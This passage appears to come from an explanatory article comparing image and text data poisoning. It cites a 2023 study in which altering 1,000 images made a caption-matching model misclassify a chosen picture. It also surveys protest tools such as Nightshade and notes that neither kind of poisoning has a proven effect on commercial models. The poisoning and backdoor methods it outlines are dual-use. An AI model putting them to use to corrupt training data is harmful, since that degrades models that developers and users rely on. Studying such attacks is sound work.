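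Small amounts of poisoned data can also affect models trained on pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested a model that matches pictures with captions and does not generate them. Changing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the training data, made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. The researchers chose pictures hosted on domains that anyone could have bought for $1,000 in total, but replaced them only in their own copy of the dataset. An attack on one chosen picture is closer to a backdoor than to a false fact, because little else in the data contradicts it.

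### In what sense images are ahead

Image poisoning offers owners more mature tools than text poisoning does. An artist can install Nightshade, post a picture that still looks right to visitors, and cite experiments in which such pictures changed a model. A writer can use ShieldFont, which is better at keeping text out of a corpus than at teaching a model anything, or services such as Poison Fountain, whose effect on models nobody has measured. The image tools are more convenient and better tested, but they don't give lasting protection because the alterations are easy to remove.

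Research on text poisoning attacks is at least as mature as research on image poisoning, and it is ahead on pretraining. Little of it helps a protesting site owner, because most of the experiments put the poison directly into the training data, in amounts that one website could not supply.

Neither image poisoning nor text poisoning has a proven effect on a commercial model. Shan and colleagues corrupted open models they had trained or updated themselves, and Shan said in 2023 that it was unclear what companies were doing about such attacks. Tools for altering images have since been downloaded millions of times, but no published experiment has traced faults in a company's image generator to pictures that artists altered, or false answers from its chatbot to pages that a writer poisoned in protest.
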